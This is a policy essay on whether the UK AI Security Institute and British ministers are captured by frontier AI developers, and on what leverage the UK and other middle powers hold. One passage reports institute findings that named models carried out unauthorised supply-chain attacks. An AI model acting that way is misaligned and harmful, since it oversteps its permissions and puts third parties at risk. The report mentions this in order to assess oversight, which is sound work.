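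Less money goes from the companies to the government. Taxpayers pay the institute's running costs, which helps protect it from company influence. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research grant programme that the institute launched in July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised credits to the government's new biosecurity laboratory. This help is voluntary, so the companies can decline to renew it.

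### Meetings with ministers

Kyle held 15 meetings with seven large American technology companies or their representatives between January and March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) lists four with Google, four with Anthropic, two each with Amazon and OpenAI, and one each with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, called him "too cosy" with the companies. DSIT said it made "no apologies" for talking to an industry that employs nearly two million people in the UK. Kyle said at a Google event, where he announced an agreement with the company, that meeting technology companies was "how you deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*.

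Fifteen meetings in three months is little more than one a week, which doesn't seem excessive for a technology secretary. Some of the four meetings with Anthropic may have been about the memorandum he signed that February. Developers also give the institute access to their models voluntarily, so a minister who refused to meet them would not be helping the institute.

The rise is steeper over a longer period. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found that recorded AI-related lobbying of British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament rose from 42 engagements in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. A large rise was to be expected after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The imbalance in the lobbying is more worrying. In 103 such meetings in Scotland since 2022, lobbyists pressed for more AI or more infrastructure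 for it in 63% and discussed the risks in 9%. Transparency International UK also cites research by Spotlight on Corruption, which found that businesses made up 79% of the organisations lobbying the UK government on data centres over two years, and that only two community groups got a meeting.

These figures are weak evidence about lobbying on frontier AI safety, because Scottish ministers don't oversee the institute and much of the lobbying was about where to put data centres. They also omit many contacts, because ministers need not declare WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls from lobbyists, and special advisers need not declare their contacts at all. In May 2026 the Guardian reported that the prime minister's business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. So if a developer had asked Downing Street to drop the promised AI bill, the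 request might not appear in the official record.

### Hiring from the developers

Several of the institute's senior staff came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, joined in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, joined in 2024 after leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving described the job as technical work "motivated by policy" and said one of its main aims was to inform governments about the risks.

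The institute has to do some of this hiring to get the expertise it needs. Knowing how developers build a frontier model's safeguards helps in breaking them, and in 2023 few people outside the companies had that knowledge. News Times reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do a government "tour of duty".

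However, researchers on a temporary tour of duty at the institute may not want to embarrass Anthropic if they expect to apply there in two years. Or they may want to impress it by finding a flaw its own staff missed, which would be good for the public. Tomek Korbak was at the institute in July 2025 when he led a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, with co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He later joined OpenAI. It is unclear how many others have moved from the institute to a leading developer.

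People who have worked for AI developers may still warn the public about AI. Irving has worked for two of the developers, and his public warnings are some of the starkest. The institute also recruits from universities, non-profits and the intelligence services, and its present directors came from government. It would be more exposed to company influence if everyone who could run a test had trained at the same two or three companies.

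### The Clifford appointment

The best-documented move from government to a developer is Matt Clifford's. He helped set up the 2023 taskforce that became the institute, and later wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan. As the prime minister's adviser on the plan, he was to advise on policies to grow the British AI sector, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*. He left that post in 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he had led since it was founded.

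On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, in charge of relations with governments outside North America. In The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he says that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would have been working for one of its suppliers. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the company's defence that he would stay out of any ARIA business involving Anthropic, and that ARIA's executives, rather than its chair, decided what to buy.

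Onwurah was not satisfied. In the letter to Narayan published by the House of Commons, she called it a "global lobbying role" and said that keeping both jobs created a "clear conflict of interest". She asked four questions:

- how the government was protecting confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment it had made before agreeing that Clifford could keep both posts;
- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic;
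- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone step out of the room.

Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Byrne wrote to ministers the same day to ask for the assessments to be made public and to ask whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and technology companies (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

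The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied for the government on 18 September. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July. They judged that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not pass it information. After the resignation, they let him remain until 6 November on stricter terms. ARIA could not enter any new partnership with Anthropic in that period and had to report every fortnight. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's last question, but he ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest.

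Nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly, and he had no say over the institute's tests. The case reflects worse on the officials, who had a month to consider an arrangement that ended less than a week after it became public. Parliament's scrutiny worked, even though neither committee chair had the power to remove him. But Clifford still has the job at Anthropic, which includes dealing with the British government he used to advise. McDonald's conditions concerned ARIA, and he mentioned no ban on contacting former colleagues.

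### Rules on conflicts of interest

The rules depend on the kind of post. For Clifford, officials applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which covers conflicts while someone is in office. The Business Appointment Rules can restrict what ministers and civil servants do in a new job after they leave. In July 2025 the government announced that it would strengthen enforcement and abolish the committee that advised on these cases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster on Propriety and ethics* (2025).

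The rules can be fairly strict. Mike Potter, formerly the government's chief digital officer, joined the advisory board of the trade body UKAI. The Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* records that he accepted a lobbying ban. For two years after leaving government, he also could not advise UKAI on any policy he had a material role in developing. A similar condition would have kept Clifford away from much of British AI policy until 2027.

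Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says there was "a reasonable concern" that people could see the appointment as offering unfair access and influence. In the appointment's favour, the letter notes that Sunak had been out of office for 14 months and would not advise on specific British policies. He has also taken a role at Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI.

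Ian Hogarth invested in AI companies before he became the institute's chair. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Since his appointment in June 2023, an agreement with his department's top official has limited the investments he can hold, and the UK government publishes his remaining interests. The public can therefore question those interests more easily than a researcher's hopes of a future job at an AI company.

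openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, by the campaigner Tom Darling, calls for a cooling-off period set in law for anyone moving from policymaking to the companies affected. For senior advisers this seems reasonable. Applied to every researcher at the institute, it would make recruitment harder still, because people already taking a large pay cut would also have to give up their likeliest next employers. A narrower rule could let researchers join a developer but bar them for a year or two from handling its dealings with the institute.

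### What the institute learns and what it publishes

Developers control most of what the institute knows about closed models. News Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models. Companies can choose to share more. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that, for the institute's tests of GPT-5, OpenAI supplied versions that do not refuse harmful requests and let the testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors.

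Developers can also withhold a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. American restrictions were probably the reason in that case, but a developer offended by a critical report could do the same without explanation.

The institute has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed its partners, and has become more willing to name them. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models under code names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. By autumn 2026 it was naming OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its reports on unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These reports are better evidence of independence than its figures on hacking ability, which developers may welcome because they also show that their models are powerful.

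Much of the institute's work is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it withholds worse findings. They also don't know whether a company can veto publication. None of the three memoranda gives a developer a veto or the institute a right to publish, and the terms of the separate access agreements are not public. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the research partnership with Google DeepMind includes joint reports. A joint report normally needs both sides' agreement, which is fine for a study of how AI might affect jobs but would be a poor way to publish a dangerous flaw in Gemini.

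Some delay before publication is justified, because criminals could use a flaw before the developer fixes it. Google's own security team, Project Zero, normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The institute could set a similar deadline, so that a developer could ask it to delay publication but not to withhold the details indefinitely. The developer might then refuse access, and it would be useful to know if it refused for that reason.

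### Telling capture from cooperation

Capture and ordinary cooperation both involve frequent meetings, shared staff and confidential information. The difference shows when officials have to choose between a company's interests and the public's.

| Sign of capture | Present? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies get far more of ministers' time than their critics do | Probably | Spotlight on Corruption's figures, which cover data centres rather than safety |
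| Senior people join the companies with few restrictions | Yes, in at least one case | Clifford's appointment |
| The institute avoids public criticism of its partners | Largely absent | Its reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 |
| Companies can block or rewrite findings | Unknown | The terms of access are not public |
| Officials go easier on a company that is also a supplier | Unknown | No public case either way |
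| Ministers make the laws that the companies want | Mixed | No AI bill, but no copyright exemption either |

Copyright is a useful test of company influence because the interests of developers and copyright owners were clearly opposed. In December 2024 ministers said they preferred to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, which was close to what the companies had asked for. Artists and peers opposed the plan, and the law still has no such exemption. The lack of an AI bill suited any developer that wanted to avoid legal duties, but ministers had other reasons to delay it. Burnham also says that people at the companies urged governments to intervene.

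The evidence of company influence is therefore stronger for ministers than for the institute, where most of the doubt comes from secrecy. The government could publish the standard terms on which developers share models, how often companies asked the institute to change or withhold a finding, and how often the institute agreed. This would remove some of the doubt without giving attackers useful information.

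## What the UK has to bargain with

Ministers can more easily resist a developer that would lose something by falling out with the UK. Several American developers now have offices and staff in London, which could help either side, because the UK can threaten to make it harder for them to operate there and they can threaten to leave.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a multinational company to its host country once the company has invested there, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". A government has to attract a mining company with tax breaks and promises, but once the company has paid for a mine it can't move, the government can ask for more. The UK's power over AI developers depends partly on how hard their British operations would be to move.

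### Google DeepMind and its American owner

Google doesn't publish how many of DeepMind's staff work in the UK. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimates roughly 1,000 to 2,000. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates about 4,000 staff worldwide in March 2026, so between a quarter and a half would be in the UK. These figures are rough, and TrueUp, a jobs site, puts the worldwide total much higher, at 7,000. DeepMind's British company reported staff costs of £1.01 billion for 2024, although other Alphabet companies formally employ its staff.

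Google DeepMind's London staff work on Gemini and on scientific models, such as AlphaGenome for genetics. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company promised British scientists priority access to its newest scientific tools. Like the rest of the memorandum, this promise is not binding.

Until August 2026, Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind from London. That month he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Google's California headquarters earlier that year. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Google's chief executive, and DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own, according to Fortune (2026). The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the head of an important coding project also moved from the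 UK, and that many of Gemini's leaders now work in one place. Google wanted to end a transatlantic split that had slowed its decisions.

Alphabet always had final authority over DeepMind. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought more independence. But a British minister could discuss Gemini with Demis Hassabis, who ran it from London. He is still there and still influential, though the person who now decides when to release a model is in California.

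American ownership also exposes the London laboratory to US government orders. The June order against Anthropic barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models. If an order with the same wording covered Gemini, many of DeepMind's London researchers would lose access to a model they helped build. The US government could suspend much of the laboratory's research in a day, whereas Alphabet would need months or years to move that research out of London.

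In November, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) announced that Google also planned to buy 6 Pancras Square, its British headquarters. The building's owners, a French asset manager and a Canadian pension fund, have agreed to sell it, according to Business Quarter's *Google agrees purchase of King's Cross headquarters* (2026). This costly commitment suggests that Google expects to stay, but an office building in central London gives the UK less bargaining power than a mine would, because Google could let or sell it.

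### Whether hosting DeepMind brought better access

DeepMind's record of sharing models with the institute is no better than that of its rivals in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to test. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and later confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

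Ten months before that release, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to test models before deploying them and to disclose what part governments had played. A group of British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter to Hassabis, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). DeepMind told Fortune that it was keeping its promises. The commitments left some room for that claim because they called for independent evaluators only "as appropriate".

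The government's response was mild. Feryal Clark told an MP in July that ministers expected every company to stand by its agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She didn't threaten DeepMind with any consequence, and it is hard to see what consequence she could have threatened.

Access then improved. In a question in January 2026, an MP assumed that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before its release, and by October the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. In between, DeepMind had signed its wider agreement with the government, and the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced that the two sides would share data and ideas. Public criticism may have helped too. Neither the agreement nor the criticism would have required DeepMind to be in London, and Anthropic, headquartered 5,000 miles away, gave the institute Mythos when no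 other foreign government body had it.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in London

Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded in London in 2026. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had just over 200 staff in the city, about 60 of them safety researchers, and was taking office space for around 800. OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States. According to City AM, it employed around 30 researchers there when it announced the plan.

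Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in the whole of 2025. A property developer said the demand was "all about talent". Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, praised British institutions that understand "what's at stake with AI safety", according to Quinn, in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. The institute may have helped to attract Anthropic, but White's praise is weak evidence of this because companies tend to compliment the host country when they open a large office.

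Anthropic could easily withdraw most of this expansion, because much of it hasn't happened yet. If the company stopped hiring in London now, it would be left with an expensive lease on a partly empty office. It also has offices in Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich, and announced another in Milan in May (Anthropic (2026)), so it could hire elsewhere in Europe. Moving existing staff would be slower and more difficult, since some would resign.

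The expansion also makes it harder for the institute to recruit. To fill its new offices, Anthropic would need nearly 600 more people, about six times the institute's technical staff. Not all of them will be researchers, but the institute will compete for some of those who are, and it can't match Anthropic's pay. Constantin makes the same point about British start-ups. But people who move to London for Anthropic may later work for the institute, as some former OpenAI and DeepMind staff already do.

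### Researchers and testing firms

The researchers are more attached to London than to any one employer. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Of those who left DeepMind worldwide in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

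When researchers leave DeepMind, the UK does not necessarily lose them. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Rivals with London offices can also hire DeepMind's staff without requiring them to move.

No company or foreign government could remove this pool quickly. It could shrink over several years if pay in California kept rising or if ministers made British visas harder to get. In June 2026 a peer asked how the UK would attract American researchers who were unhappy with their own government. The minister pointed to visas, computing power and a taskforce on global talent, according to Westminster Brief. The institute already attracts American researchers. Xander Davies, a Harvard-educated American who leads one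 of its teams of safeguard testers, chose it over a job in San Francisco, The New York Times reports.

The institute also helps to fund external research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to AISI. British testing firms also sell their services to developers. Google DeepMind (2025) lists London's Apollo Research among the outside experts who tested Gemini 3. That work gives Apollo some influence over the model but gives ministers none, because Apollo works with Google's consent and a small firm can move to California to be near its customers.

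The UK's researchers give developers a good reason to come to the country and to hesitate before leaving. Ministers can't easily use this as leverage in a dispute, since they have no power to tell several hundred people to stop working for Anthropic.

### Computing and capital

The government is also spending to make the country less dependent. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign AI capabilities", with £500 million directly for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware.

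The first part is the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company and offers up to a million hours of AI chip time, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. The government promised the fund another £60 million in the October Budget, according to HM Treasury. Ineffable Intelligence, one of the companies the fund has backed, raised more in its first funding round than the fund had available to spend in total.

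The largest item in the hardware plan is a £750 million supercomputer, due in 2030. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says that £400 million of this will buy new kinds of chip, and ministers hope some of them will be British. A further £120 million will help companies design chips, and £45 million will pay for training. The new machine will join Isambard-AI in Bristol, Dawn in Cambridge and a newer system called Zenith. Edinburgh is to get a separate £750 million supercomputer, mainly for scientific work such as climate modelling.

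These machines are useful to the institute, and the US government cannot switch off Isambard-AI, which is in Bristol and controlled by the British state. But Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and the UK would need American suppliers to expand or replace it.

At an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the £1.6 billion is worth $2.1 billion. Fortune reported in October what the four American companies with the largest budgets planned for capital spending in 2026:

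| Company | Planned for 2026 | Days needed to spend $2.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 3.5 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 3.7 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 4.5 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 5.3 |
| All four | up to $740 billion | 1.0 |

Some of Amazon's money will go on warehouses, and not all of the rest is for AI. But the British money will be spread over several years, while the companies will spend theirs in one.

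The minister wanted the UK to have "technologies that no one else can do without". The Netherlands has such a technology through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Yet the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China in 2023 under American pressure. Even an irreplaceable company may not free its country from American influence, though it gives other governments a reason to negotiate with that country.

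Arm, whose chip designs are in most smartphones and many data centres, is the nearest British equivalent. It is based in Cambridge, but SoftBank of Japan owns most of it and its shares trade in New York. The UK could use export law to restrict the designs Arm sends abroad, but doing so against American companies would damage Arm and invite retaliation, so it would be a last resort at best.

The government hopes that new chip companies will emerge alongside Arm. It says 5% of the future market for AI chips would bring the UK $50 billion (about £37.5 billion) in revenue a year. A study it published the same day put the revenue of the whole British semiconductor industry at £10.6 billion, and predicted £17 billion in 2030 if growth was high. The UK may well produce a valuable chip company, but ministers can't count on having one in any negotiation before the 2030s.

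Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model would not be at the frontier, so no American developer would make concessions to get it.

### American-funded data centres

Data centres are the closest equivalent to Vernon's mine. An American company that has spent billions building one in Northumberland can't move it to Norway. Before it builds, though, it can choose either country, and most of the largest projects in the UK are still at an early stage.

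OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British company Nscale in September 2025. The plan was to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 in time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The regulation was mainly British copyright law. The project rested on a memorandum of understanding, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, so OpenAI could stop without breaking a contract with the government.

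OpenAI was also cutting its spending before selling shares to the public, and might have paused the project regardless of British law. But the pause let it blame British rules while losing little, and embarrassed a government that had promoted the investment. In the same statement OpenAI praised its London research hub (Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*), and a few thousand experienced AI researchers are harder to find abroad than cheap electricity.

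Other projects have progressed further. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. Nscale's site at Loughton, in Essex, has had difficulty connecting to the electricity grid. At a parliamentary hearing, an MP put the UK's total capacity at about 1.6 gigawatts.

As more data centres open, the UK will gain some power over their owners. It could tax them more heavily or attach conditions to their electricity supply. It would have less control over the work done inside the data centres than over the buildings, because an owner can move its most advanced work to machines elsewhere and use the British ones for routine jobs. Ordering a data centre to shut down would also hurt British customers, and the owners would still hold what the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the "off switch".

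### Threatening to stop a company's research

Unlike an ordinary customer, a host government can threaten to restrict the research a company does in its territory. Parliament could, for example, require a licence for work on frontier models, and ministers could refuse one to any developer that withheld models from the institute.

DeepMind would have the most to lose, because more than a thousand of its staff would be unable to do their jobs. But they work on models that run on remote computers, so Google could give their projects to colleagues in California. It would then offer its best people a transfer. Kavukcuoglu and the head of the coding project moved this year without pressure from the British government, so others would presumably go if they couldn't work in London. Many would refuse, though, and the real harm to Google would be losing them to other employers or fields.

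Anthropic would lose less, because most of its staff are in the United States. In April, nearly a third of its London staff were safety researchers, so a ban would stop some of the work the UK most wants done.

Other countries would welcome the researchers. The EU's AI Act applies in France and Germany but exempts much research done before a product goes on the market, and Switzerland is outside the EU. The UK would lose jobs and probably several hundred million pounds a year in tax on DeepMind's salaries alone. Ministers who had spent years courting these companies would find that hard to explain to the Treasury. The companies know this, so they would have good reason to doubt the threat.

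It would also fail in the situation that has troubled the institute most. In September 2026 the developers withheld models from the institute because the White House had asked them to. Closing their London laboratories would have punished them for the White House's decision without getting the institute the models.

A threat to close laboratories is therefore weak, but a host government can still impose modest duties. Few companies would move hundreds of people abroad to avoid reporting dangerous incidents in a British laboratory or admitting an inspector. The cost of moving limits what the UK can demand, and the limit is highest for DeepMind, which has the largest UK staff.

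Employees may be harder for a company to ignore than ministers. FutureSearch mentions a campaign by roughly 300 of DeepMind's London staff to unionise over the company's military contracts. These staff can withhold their skills, and Google can't move those skills to California unless the staff agree to go.

### What the state knows that developers don't

The AI Security Institute was built to combine an understanding of machine learning with government expertise in security. Developers can hire almost any machine learning researcher they want, but not an intelligence service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that governments have "unique capabilities", particularly in cyber security, intelligence analysis and working out how an enemy might attack. It adds that this knowledge is most useful when the officials also understand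 machine learning.

Much of what the government knows about chemical weapons and hacking isn't for sale. When Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, scientists at the Ministry of Defence's laboratory at Porton Down identified it. They could do this because the laboratory has studied chemical weapons since 1916 and may lawfully handle substances that a company may not. A developer can hire a retired expert, but the law still forbids that person to reveal official secrets. The government also has an advantage on hacking, because GCHQ can see how hostile states use every developer's products, while a developer sees how criminals misuse its own.

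In biology, a tester needs this kind of knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker or only looks alarming. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein-design models, whose developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The study found that this works, but that further training may undo it. A second study tested whether AI agents could rebuild restricted biological tools from a published description. If they can, restricting the tools would achieve less.

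American developers can get similar help at home. The National Security Agency is larger than GCHQ, and the United States has its own weapons laboratories. Without the British testers, OpenAI would lose a second team that had independently found weaknesses in its systems, but it would still have the first team. British expertise may therefore matter more to allied governments than to the companies. British agencies also get some of their knowledge from American ones, and by convention they can't pass it on without American permission.

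Even so, this is probably the asset that would be hardest for others to replace or take away. A rival country could outbid the UK for a data centre in months, but would need many years to build an equivalent of Porton Down or GCHQ, and no company can move those institutions abroad. The main danger is neglect at home, because few people understand both AI and secret intelligence, and any of them could leave for much higher pay after serving their notice.

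The UK can't credibly threaten to withhold this expertise when it matters most. British people use the same models as Americans, so if the institute found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would tell the developer at once, even if the two were in a dispute.

The UK could withhold public recognition from developers that don't give the institute early access. The institute could publish a list of the models it had tested before release, and a bank or hospital choosing a supplier would notice which ones were missing. The government has so far rejected this. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities. Those sensitivities may justify keeping the results secret, but disclosing that a test took place reveals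 very little, and the institute admitted in September that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. Some customers might mistake the list for a certificate of safety, so the institute would have to state on it that a tested model can still be dangerous.

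## Whether middle powers can achieve together what the UK cannot alone

The UK has little that an American developer would be afraid to lose, but several countries acting together might have more. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the general case at Davos in January 2026, saying that middle powers without a seat at the table would be "on the menu". A middle power is a state with real technical and diplomatic weight other than the United States or China, such as the UK, France, Japan or Canada.

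### What countries could pool

Countries could start by combining their leverage as customers. Nine states, including the UK, signed the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety. Together their economies produce about $16 trillion a year, roughly four times as much as the UK's and half as much as America's. Suppose again that the UK provides 5% of Anthropic's revenue, and that all nine provide 20%. Leaving the UK would cost the company about as much in annual revenue as an 18-day worldwide shutdown, and leaving all nine would cost about as much as a 73-day shutdown.

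Rules in a big market also tend to spread. A company that must meet strict EU rules often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Shared rules are also cheaper to follow. If nine countries each required their own testing programme costing $50 million a year, a developer would pay $450 million a year, compared with $50 million for a single programme that all nine accepted.

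Pooling testers would help when time is short. If an American review left foreign testers only 12 days with a model, four national teams of ten could work 3,840 hours between them, which is more than a single team could work in six weeks. The teams would probably also find different flaws if a Japanese team attacked the safeguards in Japanese and a French team in French. But each extra team means more people handling a model with its safeguards off, and a developer could reasonably worry about leaks.

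Common standards would make the findings harder to dismiss. A company can blame one bad result on an odd test, but that is harder to do when three other governments have repeated the test and got the same result.

Joint action is weak because each government has a reason to leave the unpleasant part to the others. The economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem in climate policy, where every country benefits from other countries' emission cuts. In his 2015 model, a large group of countries kept cooperating only if its members charged a tariff on outsiders. The EU can shut a developer out of its 27 member countries, but the Paris Call contains no penalty.

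The Oxford researchers go further and propose that middle powers jointly develop advanced models, which they could then test and use without American permission. This would be very expensive. The four American companies with the largest budgets planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 4.6% of the combined annual output of the nine Paris Call states. The UK spends little more than half that share of its output on defence. These figures suggest that even a coalition would struggle to match the leading developers.

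### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to connect their new AI safety institutes, and launched a network in San Francisco that November. According to CEPA, the founding members were the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and the UK. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names. As coordinator, the UK can organise meetings and propose work, but it can't require members to run tests.

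The network's joint tests have mainly been experiments in how to test:

- **November 2024:** American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Small differences in how teams set up the same test changed the scores.
- **First half of 2025:** members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English.
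- **July 2025:** members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking.

This is useful because two governments can't compare their findings until they know they have measured the same thing. The UK would also have struggled to run the language tests alone. But none of the exercises gave the members an unreleased closed model, so they are poor evidence that a coalition gets better access.

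The British government became more ambitious after the institute tested Mythos. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. The UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July. Kendall said other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and that this work should not weaken the UK's relationship with the United States.

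The AI Security Institute followed this with its Australian partnership in May and its joint statement with Germany in June. In November the UK and Norway agreed to cooperate on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, and the Cabinet Office published the agreement as the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such documents are normally political promises to cooperate that neither side could enforce in court. They can still save a new institute years of work, since German testers can start from British methods instead of inventing their own.

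### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders, researchers and AI executives, about 50 of whom joined by video. In the resulting declaration, the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

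The UK signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, though not every official account shows this. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and noted that others could still join. By the next morning, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to nine, with the addition of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The British account of the meeting, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions only Burnham's offer of the institute's expertise and his plans for the G20.

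In February 2025, the UK and the United States both refused to sign a different Paris declaration. The UK signed Macron's Paris Call without the United States, which is some evidence of independence. But the risk was small, because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

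CeSIA had a point. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and could do so in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which might include giving American agencies the first look at a model.

The parties also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". In France, that could mean the standards behind the EU's AI Act. The UK has not set any binding standards for frontier models, so for now a developer can keep this promise in Britain without changing anything.

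A group of mostly smaller states had asked for more in September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, the total was 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

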